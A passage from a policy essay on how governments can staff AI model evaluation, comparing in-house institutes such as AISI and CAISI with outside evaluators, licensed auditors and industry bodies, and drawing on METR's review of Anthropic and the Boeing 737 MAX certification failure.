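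A ban on hiring from companies would have cost AISI Leung and Irving, and with them some of its ability to judge later candidates.

Paid waiting periods are much cheaper. Suppose 20 AISI researchers, earning an average of £100,000, left for AI companies each year (both figures are invented). Paying each to wait six months would cost £1 million, or about 1.5% of the £66 million AISI lists as its annual funding. The British rules allow such payments, although departments must first try to find the person other work. The greater drawback is for the researchers, whose knowledge of the latest models would go out of date while they waited. Requiring a wait of a few months only for those who have seen competitors' secrets seems a reasonable compromise.

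Recusal from a former employer's models prevents the people who know a company's systems best from testing them. An institute could let former employees design tests that it uses on every company and suggest what information to request, while someone else runs the tests on their former employer and writes the findings.

### A conflict rule or a political test?

The reported objection to Collin Burns covered his work for Anthropic but not his earlier job at OpenAI, so it doesn't seem to reflect a general conflict-of-interest rule. According to Ball, quoted by Slashdot, Burns had also given up valuable Anthropic stock, which would have removed the most obvious financial conflict. A security objection to the company isn't very convincing either. Mitchell cites a report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time.

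A proper conflict rule would be written before anyone knew who the candidates were, and it would cover former staff of every AI company. It would normally let people comply by selling shares or staying out of certain decisions, and an ethics official would apply it rather than the politicians who might benefit. The government could reasonably be stricter with a director than with other staff, because a director who can't rule on one of the leading developers is of limited use. For example, it might require a director to have spent two years away from any developer, which would have excluded Burns as well as any candidate who had just left OpenAI, Google or xAI.

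An objection to one company gives the public no such protection, since a candidate with close ties to a politically favoured company would pass. It also gives evaluators a reason to be harsh on companies in dispute with the government and gentle with its allies. Patronage creates this incentive even if every evaluator is highly qualified. Objecting to one company may also deter good applicants. A researcher who has to sell shares and move across the country to join CAISI now also has to consider the risk of losing the job within a week because of a former employer.

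## Can governments rely on outside experts instead?

AI testing jobs in government pay badly and are slow to fill, and at CAISI they also expose staff to political interference. A government could avoid much of this by leaving the testing to people it doesn't employ, such as non-profit evaluators, audit firms or researchers on loan from companies.

### The case for buying expertise

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) makes this case in detail. It examines how the US government could find experts in an AI emergency, and argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost far too much and that federal pay limits would probably make it impossible anyway. The most current knowledge is at the companies building the models, and it changes so fast that someone hired in 2025 could be out of date by 2027. A government that borrows experts can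 also ask for a virologist one month and a network specialist the next.

It also makes sense for governments to share experts because there are so few of them. METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the AI Office, so two governments benefit from one team without bidding against each other for its members.

Outside experts can also publish when officials can't. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already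 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. CAISI published no evaluations between June and November.

This is a good argument for using outside evaluators, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. The Institute for Law & AI is concerned with finding extra people within days or weeks of a crisis, and it treats permanent government capacity as important in its own right.

### Contractors and reserves

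The simplest arrangement is a contract. An agency can pay a firm or laboratory to build a set of tests, or keep experts on retainer so they can start work when called. It can also sign open-ended agreements with several firms in advance and place orders as needs arise. The Institute for Law & AI warns that these agreements take a long time to set up, so an agency has to begin arranging them before an emergency.

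The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. The government would vet experts from companies, universities and non-profits, give them security clearances and train them together, then call them up for short periods with job protection like that of military reservists. Salvador and colleagues propose a similar "Tech Force Reserve", whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs.

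A reserve of outside experts would solve a timing problem. Even the faster federal hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a top secret clearance can take more than a year. One existing scheme lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, where many of the best evaluators work. Another is open to company staff, but they cannot do work that regular employees already do.

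Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. A reservist who works for OpenAI and owns its shares should not test OpenAI's models, or probably those of its rivals. Selling the shares to serve for a few weeks is unattractive. The employer may also refuse to release its best security people during an emergency because it needs them too. A reserve drawn mainly from universities and non-profits would have fewer of these problems but less knowledge of the newest models.

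### Licensed auditors

Under a licensing system, a public body decides what a competent audit requires and approves firms that can do one. Companies then hire an approved firm, which can lose its licence for poor work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a voluntary version for Britain. AISI would help set requirements for sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. They acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's job.

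Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Plants normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their plants cut their pollution.

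An AI audit is harder to repeat than a smokestack reading, and the experiment changed several things at once. Still, governments could easily copy its conditions. Companies could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. That body would need staff able to repeat some of the tests.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would test frontier models. He based it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes how it would work. Developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could deploy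 a model in the United States only if it passed. Most board members would be independent.

According to SiliconANGLE, Hassabis wants private companies to supply most of the technical talent and computing infrastructure. That would get around federal salary limits. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the industry leaders who endorsed the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

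Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, support the general idea but compare its funding to how credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid for the ratings. Nguyen has done this kind of work in government as the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi as NIST's chief AI adviser. The three authors would let industry pay for shared testing software but not for writing the standards. They would also put funding and model access into the same multi-year agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

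Their objection about secrecy is at least as serious. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. FINRA has never had to deal with that. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence agencies to help outside evaluators improve their tests. So even their plan, which gives the evaluations to outsiders, needs some people in government who understand the tests.

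### Six companies and a December deadline

The United States is already trying a looser form of outside auditing. In September 2026, several companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, and on 3 December the administration and six of them agreed deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised:

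- By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The listed commitments also don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what evidence the company must provide or whether the public will see the results. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a weak auditor and giving it little evidence.

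Some companies will do better than that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has given METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and also works with the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But Anthropic chose these standards and can change them. Six companies hiring auditors in the same month will also compete for a small number of people. METR already skips some model releases because it lacks capacity, so some companies will probably turn to firms with much less experience.

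### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is a better guide to what outside experts can achieve, because the evaluators were skilled and had unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

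METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

Access made a difference. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers couldn't have known how close the figure was to two.

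The public still can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it said the material it removed could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. This protection is valuable because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

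METR's position was weak in other ways too. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR couldn't insist on it. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

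*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. The complaint about independence still looks overstated, given how openly METR has criticised Anthropic's reports. But METR did lack authority, because it saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

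A parliamentary committee has since faced the same limit. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. If he gets one, the committee will still need someone to judge whether the evidence supports the estimate. AISI's staff would be an obvious choice, since few other people in Britain have the skills and don't work for an AI company.

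### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei wants to copy, is the best-known example of a regulator that relied too heavily on a company's experts. The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some certification work on its behalf, because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to a unit with this authority, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them.

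Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated most of the certification work on the aircraft to Boeing, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

The FAA's staff did not fully understand what they had delegated. Boeing's early design let MCAS move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and made the software work at low speeds too, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that four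 Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training requirements.

The official inquiries reached different conclusions. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that extensive delegation is not inherently unsafe if the regulator is properly involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Different FAA teams had heard about parts of the system, but nobody had combined that information. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the certification system effective overall. In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee blamed both Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight"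 by the FAA. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Congress still lets the FAA delegate certification work to companies, but under tighter rules. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and limits the delegation of certifying critical features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also authorised money for more technical staff.

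The comparison with AI is imperfect because Boeing's employees were checking their own employer, which makes them closer to an AI company's internal safety team than to METR. Boeing also withheld information, and better FAA engineers might not have discovered all of it. But a good engineer who knew that MCAS had become four times as powerful would have had a reason to ask for a new assessment. A similar problem could arise with AI if a developer gave a model new tools or more attempts at each task after an auditor had approved it. Officials would have to know that such changes can make the old test results useless.

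### Can a government buy what it can't judge?

An agency that hires outside testers has to choose them, tell them what to test and check what they deliver. Each step requires the agency to have some of the same technical skill itself. The Institute for Law & AI reports that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialists quickly, and recommends funding people who can.

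A badly written contract can be as harmful as a bad contractor. If the contract asks only for "a standard evaluation", the contractor could test the model with a plain prompt and honestly report the low score it gets. An official who knew about elicitation, the methods used to bring out a model's full capabilities, would specify which tools the model can use and how many attempts it gets.

Checking can be much cheaper than doing all the work. Suppose auditors complete 20 evaluations in a year and do four of them carelessly, and officials repeat five chosen at random (again, the numbers are invented). There are 15,504 possible samples of five, and 4,368 of them contain no careless evaluation, so the chance of picking at least one is:

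1 − 4,368 / 15,504 ≈ 72%

If the officials always recognise carelessness when they repeat the test, they have a 72% chance of catching the auditors. If they recognise it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 27%. A small team can therefore supervise a much larger outside workforce only if its members can test well themselves, which is a reason to prefer a few excellent officials to many average ones.

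Most patients can't assess a surgeon's technique, so they trust the medical licence and the hospital. Other surgeons decide who gets the licence, and the hospital can count how many patients die. A government that can't assess an AI auditor's work has less to rely on. There is no agreed standard yet for who qualifies as an AI auditor, and a dangerous ability that an auditor missed might not become visible for years.

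A government could instead pay a second outside group to check the first. This is a good idea for important models and would probably catch many careless mistakes. It helps less when both groups depend on the same company for access, or when they disagree, since somebody has to decide which is right.

### Which tasks to buy and which to keep

| Task | Role for outsiders | Role for officials |
|---|---|---|
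| Building test tasks and software | Most of the work | Look for errors and loopholes in a sample |
| Timing human experts | All of it | Agree the method |
| Running evaluations | Most of the work | Specify the elicitation and repeat a sample |
| Responding to an emergency | Extra specialists, vetted in advance | Direct the team |
| Reading secret or redacted evidence | Only people with clearance and no conflict of interest | Obtain the evidence and judge it |
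| Choosing threats and risk thresholds | Advice | Decide |
| Ordering access, fining a company or delaying a release | Evidence and warnings | Decide and defend the decision |

Officials have to keep the decisions at the bottom of the table because those decisions impose costs or risks on other people, who need someone they can hold responsible. The EU already divides the work this way. Its scientific panel can issue alerts, but the AI Office decides how to respond. Officials should also keep the right to read redacted evidence, because a company that won't publish its research secrets might still show them to a few public employees who can't sell them or take them to a competitor.

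The choice between government staff and outside experts is hardest for running evaluations. An outside team may well run them better, and AISI has worked with outside organisations from the start. But officials who only manage contracts will gradually lose the ability to tell good work from bad, and in this field that could take as little as a year. A government that buys most of its testing should still have its own staff test at least one new frontier model from start to finish every few months, even when a contractor could do it more cheaply.
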